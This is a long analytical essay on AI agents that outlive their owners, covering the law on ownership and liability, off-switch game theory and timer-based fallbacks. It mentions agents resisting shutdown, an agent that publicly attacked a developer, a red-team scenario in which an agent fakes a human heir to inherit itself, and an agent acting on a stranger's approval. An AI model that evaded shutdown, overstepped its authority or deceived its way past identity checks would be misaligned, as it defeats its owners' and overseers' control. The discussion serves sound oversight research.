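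Even so, Fagan concludes that Parent should own everything. The comparison with calves and crops does not settle this, because an autonomous program need not resemble its source or stay near it. The philosopher David Hume even listed separateness among the things that might make one part of a compound more important than another, which would favour Orphan. Fagan therefore argues from economics that property does most good when it has one clear owner, and that Parent would spend less on building Orphan AI if it could not keep the results. The investment argument is weaker when the investor is dead and cannot spend any more, but people do build things partly for their children.

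The daughter may own the wallet but be unable to open it. She may also not want it, given the traders' claims. Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* sets out hypothetical rules for inheriting agents but leaves open what happens to an agent that nobody will accept. Heirs can generally refuse an inheritance, but refusing would not stop the trading.

### If the owner is known but out of reach

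Now suppose that the investor is alive but has moved abroad and does not answer letters. Being hard to reach does not end ownership. Intelsat still owned Galaxy 15 during the months when none of the company's commands to the satellite worked. The investor's connection to the agent is known, so the investor still owns the profits and answers for the losses. But even if a court orders the investor to pay, the traders may never get the money.

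If an agent stays outside its owner's control for long enough, the owner may lose ownership of it. Fagan compares a stray agent to a captured wild animal that escapes, which remains the captor's only if the captor gets it back fairly soon. The rules for found property depend instead on whether the item was lost or mislaid. A loose banknote on a restaurant floor is lost, and generally belongs to the finder. A wallet is more likely to count as mislaid, so the restaurant holds it for the owner, who may well come back. If nobody claims it within a reasonable time, the restaurant may keep it.

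Fagan thinks an agent that takes a long time to trace will probably count as having returned to the wild. That seems right when nobody knows who owns it. If the owner is known but silent, the agent is much more like the wallet, and whoever gains control of it should keep it safe for a while before claiming it.

### If nobody can trace the owner

According to Fagan, an agent can become untraceable in three ways. Its owner may lose it, as people lose a pet with no tag. Another agent may create it without leaving a record. Or somebody may hide the connection on purpose, for instance by having the agent pay its expenses from an anonymous cryptocurrency address. The economist Tyler Cowen has pointed out that tax is a motive for hiding, since someone who gives up ownership on paper can still use the agent's services without paying tax on them. Untaxed agents could then undercut taxed ones that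 do the same work.

For agents like these, Fagan proposes first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever catches it. The new owner would be the first person to get decrypted access, or control of the code in a readable form. This is easy to verify, and it quickly produces somebody who can pay tax and answer for harm. Fagan makes an exception for an agent on a private server that only one firm uses. The firm would own the agent, much as a landowner owns the bees that nest on the land. A large cloud provider would get no such preference, because it did nothing to attract the agent and does not control it.

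One drawback is wasted effort. If five specialists each spend a month breaking into the same agent, four of those months achieve nothing. A more serious problem is that American law currently forbids such break-ins, as Fagan acknowledges, and changing it would tempt people to treat other people's agents as ownerless. The trading agent's host would be the most tempted. The harness and its copy of the wallet key are on the host's own machine, so the host would probably break in first, and it would profit whenever a quiet customer turned out to be untraceable. A public notice and a waiting period, as with the wallet in the restaurant, would make the rule much safer.

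Sometimes nobody will want the agent. Suppose breaking the encryption costs $20,000 and the wallet holds $5,000. Fagan suggests that governments or charities should then offer a bounty, which would have to be more than $15,000 in this case. The bounty is worth paying if it costs less, including administration, than the damage the agent would otherwise do. The same would apply to an agent that defrauds people and hides among ordinary network traffic. A bounty could also encourage people to release agents so they can collect the reward for catching them, so the payer would need to investigate where each one came from.

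Fagan rejects letting the state own every untraceable agent by default, because the state would not control an agent until somebody had secured it, and without competitors it would have little reason to hurry. This is a good argument for paying outsiders to catch agents, but they could do so just as well if the state owned the agents and paid them a fee.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, suggests how poor the records can be. Early in 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found its database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database linked them to only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents each. Fortune (2026) reported soon afterwards that the site's count had passed 1.6 million.

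These figures don't reliably show how many agents were active. Anyone could register a million agents with a short program, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was software or a person. The owners' identities are no more certain, because an email address does not prove who someone is. Still, anyone harmed by one of these agents would have had to start from those records to find its owner. If an owner with 88 agents died, all 88 would lose their owner at once.

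### Suing the ship

Leibo and colleagues consider what happens when the search for an owner has failed. They imagine an agent much like the investor's, which supports itself for years after its owner's death and then does harm. Their solution comes from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts allow an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). The injured party sues the ship itself, and the authorities arrest it in port. If no owner appears and pays, the court sells the ship or its cargo to pay the claim.

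On this model, the traders would sue the trading agent. A court could seize the money in its wallet, or "arrest" its software by ordering the host to stop running it. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be sued without gaining a vote or any claim to kind treatment. They also borrow from Roman law, under which a slave could do business with a separate fund, the *peculium*, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. An agent might likewise have to put up money or carry insurance before it starts work.

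They doubt that requiring a responsible person for every agent would be enough. The person may die, hide, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, a defence that AB 316 leaves open. An ownerless agent can also be useful. Leibo and colleagues describe one that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that keeps doing so after its owner has died. A legal status would allow it to continue under supervision. Without one, the only choices might be to shut it down or leave it alone.

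American company law may already indirectly allow something similar. Fagan discusses an idea from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which a person forms a limited liability company, binds it by agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws. Under the uniform act that many states follow, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days. But that rule may not be mandatory, and New York's version lets the company's agreement set a different period. Fagan considers it uncertain whether a company can legally remain without members permanently.

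The comparison with ships has some weak points. Unlike a ship, an agent can copy itself, so one facing a penalty might start again elsewhere under a new name, as dishonest directors do when they close an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and want agents to have lasting identities and money at stake. Arresting a ship works so well partly because the owner comes forward to get it back. Nobody will come forward for an ownerless agent, so the traders will get no more than what is in the wallet. The method therefore works better when an owner exists but is ignoring letters than when there is no owner.

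A court could also seize the wallet without treating the agent as a legal person. It could treat the wallet as property with no known owner and pay the traders out of it. The ship is a good precedent for letting courts act against an agent's money and hosting, but a much weaker one for letting the agent own the money.

### A named person, or no service

Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, thinks any legal status for agents would be a mistake. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, he calls it "responsibility laundering", because it would let people say that the agent did it, not them. Software can produce an apology, but it cannot suffer a penalty or repair the damage. Schiavi wants every agent to work within written limits under a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised those limits, can stop the agent at any time and answers for what it does. A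 publicly named person would have helped Scott Shambaugh, because the operator of the agent that attacked him came forward only anonymously.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a public register that would list each agent as a legal object and tie it to one or more identified people or companies. Organisations would admit only registered agents, so an unregistered one could not easily open an exchange account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans must own. It could hold property and go to court, and each of its acts would have to carry a digital certificate that leads back to the owners.

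Until someone updated the register after the investor's death, the trading agent would still be registered to the investor, and nothing in the entry would look wrong. The register would need to list a successor for every name or make registrations expire. An A-corp would work better after a death, because the heirs could inherit the shares without first having to find the agent.

Refusing service is a partial answer to Leibo and colleagues. If hosts and exchanges turned away every agent without a living sponsor, few ownerless agents would last long enough to do much harm. But a few hosts in countries with no such rule would be enough to keep some of them running. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among the limits of their design. Customers might prefer an unregistered agent if it charged less because it avoided tax.

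Registration should come first, since it works before any harm is done, and seizure can deal with unregistered agents. Schiavi's worry then becomes manageable, because courts could act against an agent directly only when a proper search had found no owner, and a judgment against the agent would not protect an owner who turned up later.

### Feral agents

Hu and Fangting also insist on a human owner, but in a work of speculative design, which invents something from the future to bring out problems in the present. They invent a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir does not claim the agent, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a commons.

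Hu and Fangting extend their comparison of ownerless agents with feral animals to the law, which depends more on an animal's category than on what it can do. Owners answer for the harm their domestic animals cause, while a wild animal belongs to nobody until somebody catches it. Feral animals fall in between, and lawmakers treat them unevenly. The United States, for example, protects wild horses as part of its heritage but treats feral pigs as pests to be exterminated. Nobody pays for the damage a feral animal does. That damage comes from thriving animals rather than defective ones, and Hu and Fangting cite an estimate that free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States. An agent could likewise ruin other traders just by being very good at trading.

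Wildlife law offers several models for dealing with ownerless agents. Lawmakers could ban abandoning them, as many do with pets, or let whoever captures one keep it, which is Fagan's rule. Exchanges and the issuers of digital currencies could refuse to deal with them, as border officials keep out invasive species. A few agents might become popular enough for people to want them protected.

The comparison with animals fails when an agent cannot be shut down. Authorities can kill feral pigs as a last resort, but Hu and Fangting describe agents on networks deliberately designed without an off switch. An animal without food dies, whereas one of these agents stops when it runs out of money and can start again decades later if anyone adds money to its wallet. Even the developers of Spore.fun, the nearest real example, kept a way to stop their agents. The investor's agent is easier to stop because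 it runs on a rented computer that the host could quickly switch off. An agent on a rented computer should also be easier to trace than a stray cat, because it leaves a trail of payments.

Hu and Fangting tested their imaginary standard by taking turns to attack and defend it, with the help of language models. In one attack, bribed witnesses have a living owner declared dead so that someone else can take the agents. In another, the promise of an automatic transfer gives people a reason to kill the owner. In the last, an agent hires people to pass identity checks, uses the results to create a fictitious human, and names that human as its heir, so that it in effect inherits itself when the real owner dies. None of this has happened, so it is not evidence that agents can do it. But the attacks do show a weakness in every scheme that relies on a named person, including the register and the A-corp,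 because each works only if somebody checks that the person exists.

### Do any of these rules depend on goals?

| Rule | What has to be shown | Must the system have goals? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | The defendant developed, modified or used the AI | No |
| Accession | A close connection with something the owner has | No |
| First possession or a bounty | Who took control first | No |
| An action against the agent, as against a ship | Harm, and something to seize | No |
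| A registered person | Whose name is on the register | No |
| A fine meant to deter the agent itself | That the agent would act differently to avoid it | Yes |

California's definition of artificial intelligence covers machines that infer, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to turn inputs into outputs. The traders would not have to prove that the objectives were the agent's own, so a goal that came only from the investor would be enough. The water robot on a timetable would probably fall outside the definition because it infers nothing. Its owner would have to answer for it under ordinary law, where machine autonomy was never an excuse.

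The scholars mostly agree that goals are irrelevant. Fagan's definition of an autonomous tool requires only that it be useful, work without oversight and be made by humans. Leibo and colleagues think the important question is whether it is useful to treat an agent as if it had goals, not whether it "truly" has them. Even intent may not require a mind. The law firm Jones Walker summarises an argument by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay that courts have always inferred intent from conduct, and have attributed it to companies, which have no minds.

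Purpose matters more in the rules for human employees. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an employer does not answer for what an employee does in an independent course of conduct, with no intention of serving the employer. If courts extended that rule to software, a company could escape liability by showing that its agent had been pursuing something of its own. The company would then present measures of goal-directedness in court to try to prove that its machine had a will. AB 316 rules out most of that argument in California, and other states would be wise to do the same.

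Deterrence is the one purpose for which a system's goals clearly matter. Arbel and colleagues expect that people will not be able to supervise every agent, so the law will have to give agents their own reasons to behave. A fine can do this only if it falls on something with stable, coherent goals that the fine would set back. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues instead that legal liability cannot discipline a model because a model does not feel the threat of it. But deterrence probably does not require feeling. An agent that keeps its balance growing by avoiding bad trades could avoid fines in the same way, provided it can tell which of its actions led to them.

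An engineer could test whether a fine would deter the trading agent by running a copy in a simulated market and charging it $100 for each burst of cancelled orders. If the copy soon stops sending them, a fine might work on the real agent. If it keeps sending them at a loss, the court should take the wallet instead.

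## What should the system do when nobody answers?

A court can deal with the trading agent only after somebody has lost money. It would be better for the agent to stop, or at least become more cautious, once the investor stops answering. But an agent that stops can't finish its task, so it has a reason to carry on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

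Simple game theory shows why a machine can also have a reason to wait for a person's decision, but that reason applies only when there is a person to wait for.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can take the action it is considering without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead.

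Suppose the trading agent is considering moving the balance to a new exchange, which charges lower fees but may be badly run. By the agent's estimate, the move is worth +10 to the investor with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, in hundreds of dollars. If the investor knows which it is, the three choices are worth

$$\begin{aligned}\text{act at once}&=0.6\times10+0.4\times(-10)=2\\ \text{switch off}&=0\\ \text{wait for the investor}&=0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6\end{aligned}$$

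Waiting is worth the most because the investor allows the move when it would gain 10 and stops it when it would lose 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human will press it only when stopping the robot is better than letting it act.

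The argument requires the robot to be unsure what the action is worth. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by asking, and it stands to lose if the human might wrongly say no. This is a concern for a machine that runs for years. The trading agent may grow more confident with every month of trades, and so have less reason to consult anyone, even if it has learned only about the market and not about what the investor wants.

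The human also has to be good at deciding. If the investor judges correctly with probability $q$, whether the move is good or bad, waiting is worth $10q-4$. That is more than the 2 expected from acting without asking only if $q$ is above 0.6, which is how often an investor who always said yes would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

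*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a robot that can have information the human lacks. The robot then sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, even if the human is perfectly rational. An operator who comes back after six months may likewise know much less than the machine about what has happened in the meantime.

### When no answer will come

Now suppose the investor has died. If the harness treats silence as a refusal, waiting is worth 0, the same as switching off. Acting is still worth 2, so the agent does better by acting. If the harness treats silence as consent, the move goes ahead unless somebody objects, so waiting is also worth 2 and asking for approval only delays the move.

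Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly consider a human whose response has nothing to do with whether the action is good. If the action goes ahead with probability $p$, waiting is worth $p$ times the expected value of acting, which can never beat the better of acting and switching off. The robot learns that it was about to make a mistake when a sensible person presses the switch, but it learns nothing from a lightning strike that shuts it down or from the silence of someone who has died. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, of which an absent human is an extreme case.

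In this game, an abandoned agent should sometimes switch itself off. If the two probabilities were reversed, for example, acting would be worth −2 and the agent should switch off. But the choice now depends on the agent's own estimate, which nobody is there to check.

In practice, the agent would not know whether anyone was there. Suppose it starts out 95 per cent sure that the investor is reachable, and a reachable investor has an even chance of answering on any given day. After five silent days, the agent should be only 37 per cent sure, and after six, 23 per cent. Suppose also that an answer is worth 4 more than acting without one, and each day's delay loses 0.5. Waiting a sixth day is worthwhile, because the chance of an answer that day is about 19 per cent and $0.19\times4$ is more than 0.5. Waiting a seventh is not, because the chance has fallen to 11 per cent. The agent would therefore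 move the money after six days, even though the investor might only be on holiday for a fortnight. Different numbers could make it wait longer, but as long as each day's delay causes some loss, it would eventually stop waiting.

The agent could also ask someone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an uncertain machine may even seek out human oversight, but their argument works here only if the person it asks decides by the investor's preferences. The agent called Ash asked a stranger to confirm before it reset its owner's email account, and she approved because the reset suited her. The investor's daughter would be a better choice, if the investor's agent knew about her, though she may not want what the investor wanted.

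If an unattended machine should hold back, then, it must be for some other reason than the value of asking.

### The limits of its authority

Suppose a neighbour agrees to water someone's plants for a week, and the owner doesn't come back. The neighbour shouldn't install a new kitchen, even if they are sure the owner would love one and are right, because the owner hasn't given them permission.

If the investor required approval for any transfer to a new exchange and never gave it, the agent has no permission to make the transfer, even though acting is worth 2 and waiting 0. The limit has to rule the transfer out altogether. If breaking the limit only added a penalty to the calculation, a large enough expected profit would outweigh it.

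OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes a similar view of a much grander aim, benefiting humanity. That is the company's goal, but OpenAI does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command, even where some people would disagree with the result.

This reason for restraint gives little guidance on what the agent should do within its permissions, and the investor told it to buy and sell. Whether the investor's death ended that permission is a legal question. People also give unstated permissions. If a pipe bursts, the neighbour should turn off the water, even though the agreement mentioned only plants. The owner would be annoyed if the neighbour did nothing.

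### Errors in its estimates

The agent's estimate of 0.6 could easily be wrong. The transfer is worth nothing if the true probability is 0.5, and −2 if it is 0.4.

Choosing the best-looking option makes this worse. If 20 possible trades are all worth nothing and an agent's estimates are typically off by about $10 in either direction, the best-looking trade will appear to be worth about $19 on average, because the agent has picked its own largest overestimate. When the investor was there to review proposals, they would have caught some of these overestimates using common sense, but now the agent makes the trade without that check.

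The possibility of error alone is no reason to prefer stopping, since errors can also make an agent too timid. The agent could allow for error by lowering its estimates and acting if the result is still positive, but it would also have to work out how much to lower them. If training has given it a mistaken idea of what the investor wants, it will probably use the same idea to check its work.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, addresses this kind of mistake. It says that training is far from perfect and that any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. It therefore asks Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". This argument is about not obstructing people who try to correct the model. When there are no such people, the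 same worry is a reason to set the system's limits beforehand, so that it does not have to decide how far to trust its own judgement.

### Mistakes that nobody will correct

The possible loss of 10 may have assumed that somebody was watching. If the new exchange began refusing withdrawals, the investor would have noticed and rescued most of the money. With nobody watching, the agent might keep sending money there and lose 20. The transfer is then worth

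$$0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$$

and the agent should leave the money where it is. More generally, the transfer is a bad bet if an uncorrected failure would cost more than 15. The agent can reach this conclusion even if its probabilities are exactly right and it cares only about the balance, which makes this the easiest of the reasons to build into a machine that works by calculating expected value.

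The operator's absence is only a limited reason for restraint. A $10 trade cannot go very wrong whether or not anyone is watching, and a mistake the agent can detect and reverse by itself is not much more serious when the operator is away. The right amount of restraint depends on how far a mistake could spread before something stopped it.

The best reason for an unattended machine not to begin anything new is that doing so would exceed its authority, however good its estimates are. The harm that uncorrected mistakes could do is more useful for deciding which permitted activities it should continue.

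### Developers' rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published rules for their models that bear on this, though mostly with other problems in mind.

Under the January 2026 version of Claude's Constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that its legitimate overseers have been displaced, for instance because someone has stolen the files that make up the model. Even then, it should not deceive people, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

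The investor's death is different because nobody has stolen anything, and Anthropic would still be at the top of the chain of people and companies that Claude answers to, although it would not be watching this particular account. The constitution's advice on long-running work fits this case better. If Claude notices that no human is aware that a process is still running, it can bring the work to an orderly close or try to get a person's attention. Either response would suit the trading agent, but it might not notice, because a stream of prices doesn't show that the investor is dead. The constitution also doesn't set a length of silence after which Claude should assume that nobody is there.

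OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agreed scope before a model works autonomously. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause to ask. It must also include a shutdown timer, a time or condition after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. If the investor had agreed to a 30-day timer, the agent would have stopped within 30 days of the last confirmation, even if it never learned of the death.

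That is the most useful published rule for ordinary absence, but it has gaps. An investor who dislikes reminders might agree to a period of ten years. The model may also be unable to tell how much time has passed, because the harness calls it afresh in each cycle with the same instructions. Unless the harness records when a person last confirmed those instructions, they look as current as they did on the day the investor wrote them.

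Microsoft published a draft code for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models must stay within the bounds operators set and must not expand their goals by themselves. They must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and any sub-agents they use must follow rules at least as strict. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

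The rule about failing applies when a request goes unanswered. Suppose the investor requires approval for trades above $1,000, and the agent asks to make one for $5,000 but nobody replies. It could split the trade into ten of $500, each of which is allowed, but that would get around the approval requirement, so it should let the trade fail.

Accepting shutdown by authorised people helps less when the only authorised person is dead. Neither Gibson nor THE Journal mentions a rule for that case, or for a case where failing the task would hurt somebody.

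### When stopping does harm

A monitor that tracks a hospital patient's breathing might call a nurse if the breathing falters. If the nurse does not respond, the monitor should keep measuring, sound the alarm louder and call another ward. If it were designed to go passive when nobody answered, it would switch itself off when the patient most needed it.

Or suppose a repair robot has turned off a building's water to replace a pipe, and then loses contact with its operator. If it stops, the whole building is without water. In the off-switch game, switching off has a value of 0. This is harmless mathematically because only the differences between the choices matter, but it makes it easy to forget that switching off can be a bad outcome. Say that stopping halfway is worth −8, and finishing the repair is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Finishing is then better than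 stopping by 10, whereas acting was better than switching off by only 2 in the exchange example. Even if nobody will correct a botched repair, finishing remains the better choice unless a failure is worse than −35.

Stopping whenever contact is lost also lets anyone who can interrupt communications disable the system. A burglar, for example, could disable a security robot by jamming its radio.

However, one could use this argument to justify keeping almost any machine running. If the trading agent stops, the investor's heirs miss out on whatever it would have earned, which is arguably a harm. One reasonable test is whether stopping would leave people worse off than if the machine had never started. The building's occupants would be worse off if the repair robot left the job half done, because they had water before it arrived. The patient would be worse off too, because the nurse would have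 looked in more often if there had been no monitor. The heirs would not be, because their balance would only stop growing, as it would have if the investor had never bought a trading agent.

However, the trading agent can't always pass the test by stopping immediately. It may have borrowed cryptocurrency and sold it, betting that the price would fall. If it stops there and the price rises, the cost of buying the currency back has no upper limit. To avoid leaving the estate worse off than if it had never traded, the agent has to buy the currency back before it stops.

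### Finish or make safe, and start nothing new

These cases suggest a compromise. When nobody answers, the system should finish the work its operator authorised or leave that work in a safe condition, and should start nothing new. This keeps the system within its authority without leaving a building with no water. It also requires much less judgement than working out the expected value of every possible action.

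| System | What it should finish or make safe | What it should not start | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair robot | Fit the new pipe, or cap the old one and turn the water back on | The next repair on its list | It may need to buy a part |
| Patient monitor | Keep measuring and raise the alarm elsewhere | Any new treatment | Monitoring has no natural end |
| Water robot | Complete the trip it is on | Another trip | People may still be drinking |
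| Trading agent | Return what it has borrowed | New bets on prices | "Grow the balance" has no natural end |
| GenericAgent, overnight | Complete the check it is running | Another check | Its user wanted it to find work while they were away |

The rule works best for the repair robot, whose job has a clear beginning and end. Buying a part would normally count as something new, but it seems acceptable if the part is cheap and the operator had already approved the repair. If the part is expensive, the robot can cap the pipe and leave the decision to somebody else.

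The rule restrains the trading agent only if each trade counts as a separate task. If the task is to grow the balance, the agent will never finish it, and every new trade is part of work already under way. The case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, shows the danger of defining tasks too broadly. One could describe the post as part of the job of getting the agent's code accepted. On a narrower definition, that job ended when Shambaugh closed the request, and the post was a new task that needed somebody's approval.

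The patient monitor's task also has no end, but interpreting it narrowly would be dangerous. If each measurement were a separate task, the monitor would take one more and stop. The patient depends on the monitor from minute to minute, so it should continue until another monitor or a nurse takes over. The compromise therefore needs an exception for services that people rely on.

Whether the water robot comes under this exception depends on whether the campers are still there. If they have gone home, it should finish its trip and park. If they are still there but the robot's operator, the engineer who looked after it, has died, parking would leave them without water. So a designer has to decide separately how the robot should respond to losing its operator and to losing its users. A robot that couldn't detect either loss would have to rely on something simpler, such as a button at the cistern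 that the campers press every few days.

GenericAgent raises a different problem because it starts work when its user is away. Applied strictly, the rule against starting new work in the operator's absence would forbid what the user wanted done overnight. The system should be allowed to start such work if the user has given permission, but that permission should have an end date, because a user who asks for overnight security checks has not asked for them to continue for ten years.

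The hardest item is the trading agent's hosting bill. Once the agent has returned what it borrowed, it could stop trading and hold the money. If it also stops paying for its computer, the host will eventually delete the harness, along with what may be the only copy of the wallet's key that the heirs could ever find. Paying the bill is therefore part of keeping the money safe, and the investor told the agent to pay it first. But it also keeps an ownerless agent running. An agent that has stopped trading needs very little computing, so $5,000 could sustain it for many years with nobody looking for it.

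Waiting for a fixed period seems best. The agent might pay for another year, send a monthly message to any address it has for the investor, and then shut down. Some heirs would find the wallet too late and wish the agent had waited, but the investor could have avoided this by giving someone else a copy of the key.

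## How should operators limit a system that may outlast them?

The investor has to take precautions while alive, such as making a spare copy of the wallet's key, setting spending limits and expiry dates, and leaving instructions about who takes over. Engineers and governments have faced this problem for more than a century with machines far simpler than an AI agent, and they have settled on similar answers.

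### Mines, spacecraft, cars and weapons

In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed on rules for naval mines that explode on contact. Article I of their convention requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

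The one-hour limit requires only a clock, so it works even if the mine cannot detect anything. The mooring rule takes effect as soon as a mine breaks loose, because ships can avoid a known minefield but not a drifting mine. The torpedo rule ends the weapon's mission when its one attempt fails. A similar rule would suit some AI agents. Under such a rule, MJ Rathbun would have stopped when Scott Shambaugh rejected its code.

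Under Article III, once anchored mines are no longer being watched, the country that laid them must tell shipowners where the danger zones are as soon as military needs allow. An operator who loses contact with a trading agent could likewise warn the exchanges where the agent trades, much as Intelsat worked with rival companies while its Galaxy 15 satellite drifted past theirs.

The convention had large gaps. Countries without suitable mines promised only to convert the ones they had "as soon as possible". The rules applied in a war only if every country fighting in it had joined the convention. The rules have never strictly applied in any war, although they influenced the customary law on sea mines.

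Spacecraft engineers use a timer that controllers reset by command from the ground. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, each carry one (Ludwig and Taylor, *Voyager Telecommunications*). Controllers usually reset it every week. If the timer runs out, the on-board computer treats the silence as a fault in its own equipment and switches to spare receiving parts until a command gets through. After four failed rounds, it stops trying and runs a stored programme that collects measurements and sends them to Earth until the spacecraft stops working.

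Voyager 2's computer made such a switch on 6 April 1978, reportedly because controllers had neglected to send a command. Ludwig and Taylor confirm that a lapse on the ground, like a broken receiver, can set off the timer. The spare receiver had a failed capacitor. Controllers switched back to the main receiver, but it soon failed too, and nobody could command the spacecraft for seven days, until the computer switched to the damaged spare again.

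The spare receiver could pick up only signals within 100 hertz of the right frequency, a thousandth of the normal range, and a temperature change of a quarter of a degree would shift that frequency by 100 hertz. Engineers prepared tapes that slowly varied the frequency of their transmissions to compensate for the spacecraft's motion. According to Butrica in *Voyager*, a station near Madrid sent the first test signals on 13 April, and the reply came 53 minutes later. In October, engineers filled Voyager 2's memory with commands for a bare-minimum visit to Jupiter and Saturn, in case they lost contact again. The first switch, which began a week of trouble, was probably a false alarm, but the second responded to a real failure and saved the mission.

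A system can also reset itself on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything is wrong. In 2023, mistaken commands turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth, and Universe Today reported that controllers expected to hear from it after its next scheduled reset, on 15 October. That reset would have happened even if nobody had noticed the loss of contact, though controllers restored contact in August.

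An automated car can wait only seconds for its driver to respond. Under UN Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system must ask the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It slows down with its hazard lights flashing and normally comes to a stop.

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other uncrewed vehicles, if they lost communications, from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. This rule is close to the compromise of finishing authorised work and starting nothing new.

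| System | What starts the clock | Wait | Fallback state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored mine, 1907 rule | The person who laid it loses control | At most an hour | Harmless |
| Voyager 2 in 1978 | No command from Earth | Seven days | Spare receiver, then a stored mission |
| Galaxy 15 after its first failure | No command from Intelsat | 21 days | Communications payload off |
| Lane-keeping car | The driver ignores a request to take over | At least 10 seconds | Slows and stops |
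| US semi-autonomous weapon | Communications fail | None | No new targets |

Designers commonly program a system to detect that it has lost contact with its operator, wait for a set time and then enter a fallback state that they chose beforehand. The right fallback depends on what the machine would do if it carried on. A drifting mine can sink any ship it hits, so it has to become harmless. Voyager 2 is no danger to anyone, and switching it off would lose measurements that nobody can repeat, so its fallback is to keep operating without instructions.

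### How long should the wait be?

If the wait is too short, the system stops when its operator is only busy. If it is too long, an abandoned system keeps running. The best wait balances these costs. Suppose that

- the operator checks in at random moments, $r$ times a day on average;
- the system stops if $T$ days pass without a check-in, and restarts at the next one;
- each false stop costs $F$;
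- on any day there is a small probability $q$ that the operator is gone for good;
- each day that the system runs after that costs $h$.

With random check-ins, the chance that a gap between two of them lasts longer than $T$ days is $e^{-rT}$. About $r$ gaps begin each day, so false stops cost $rFe^{-rT}$ a day on average. If the operator disappears just after checking in, the system runs for another $T$ days and does damage worth $hT$. The probability of losing the operator on any given day is $q$, so this adds $qhT$ to the average daily cost:

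$$C(T)=rFe^{-rT}+qhT$$

Lengthening the wait slightly saves false stops at a rate of $r^2Fe^{-rT}$ and adds damage at a rate of $qh$. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

$$T^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{r^2F}{qh}\right)$$

For example, an operator might check in once a day on average and have a 1-in-1,000 chance of disappearing on any given day. If a false stop costs $500 and unattended running costs $1,000 a day, the system's best wait between the last check-in and stopping is $\ln 500$, or about 6.2 days.

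| Wait | Average daily cost of false stops | Average daily cost of unattended running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $184 | $1 | $185 |
| 6.2 days | $1 | $6.20 | $7.20 |
| 14 days | Less than a cent | $14 | $14 |
| 30 days | Almost nothing | $30 | $30 |

With these numbers, a wait that is a week too long costs far less than one that is five days too short.

If unattended running costs $100,000 a day instead, the best wait falls to about 1.6 days. The formula depends on the logarithm of the damage, so a hundredfold increase in damage shortens the wait by only 4.6 days. Few operators know their own $q$, but a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the answer by only 2.3 days. For a trading agent that loses $50 a week, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a wait of about 11 days.

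A wait of 1.6 days would cause a false stop every five days on average, which few operators would accept. They would do better to check in more often. With four check-ins a day, the best wait is 1.1 days, false stops happen about once every 20 days, and the average total cost falls from $261 to $135 a day.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that check-ins come at random. If the investor always checks in on Sundays, the formula gives a wait of 16 days, but eight would be enough because a missed Sunday is already a warning. Holidays are another problem. A six-day wait would stop the agent every time the investor went away for a fortnight, so an operator should be able to announce an absence and extend the wait until a stated date.

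The derivation also counts the full wait after every loss, as if the operator always disappeared just after checking in. On average, part of the wait has already passed when the operator disappears. Correcting for this adds 1 to the fraction inside the logarithm, which barely changes the 6.2-day figure but raises the 1.6-day figure to 1.8 days.

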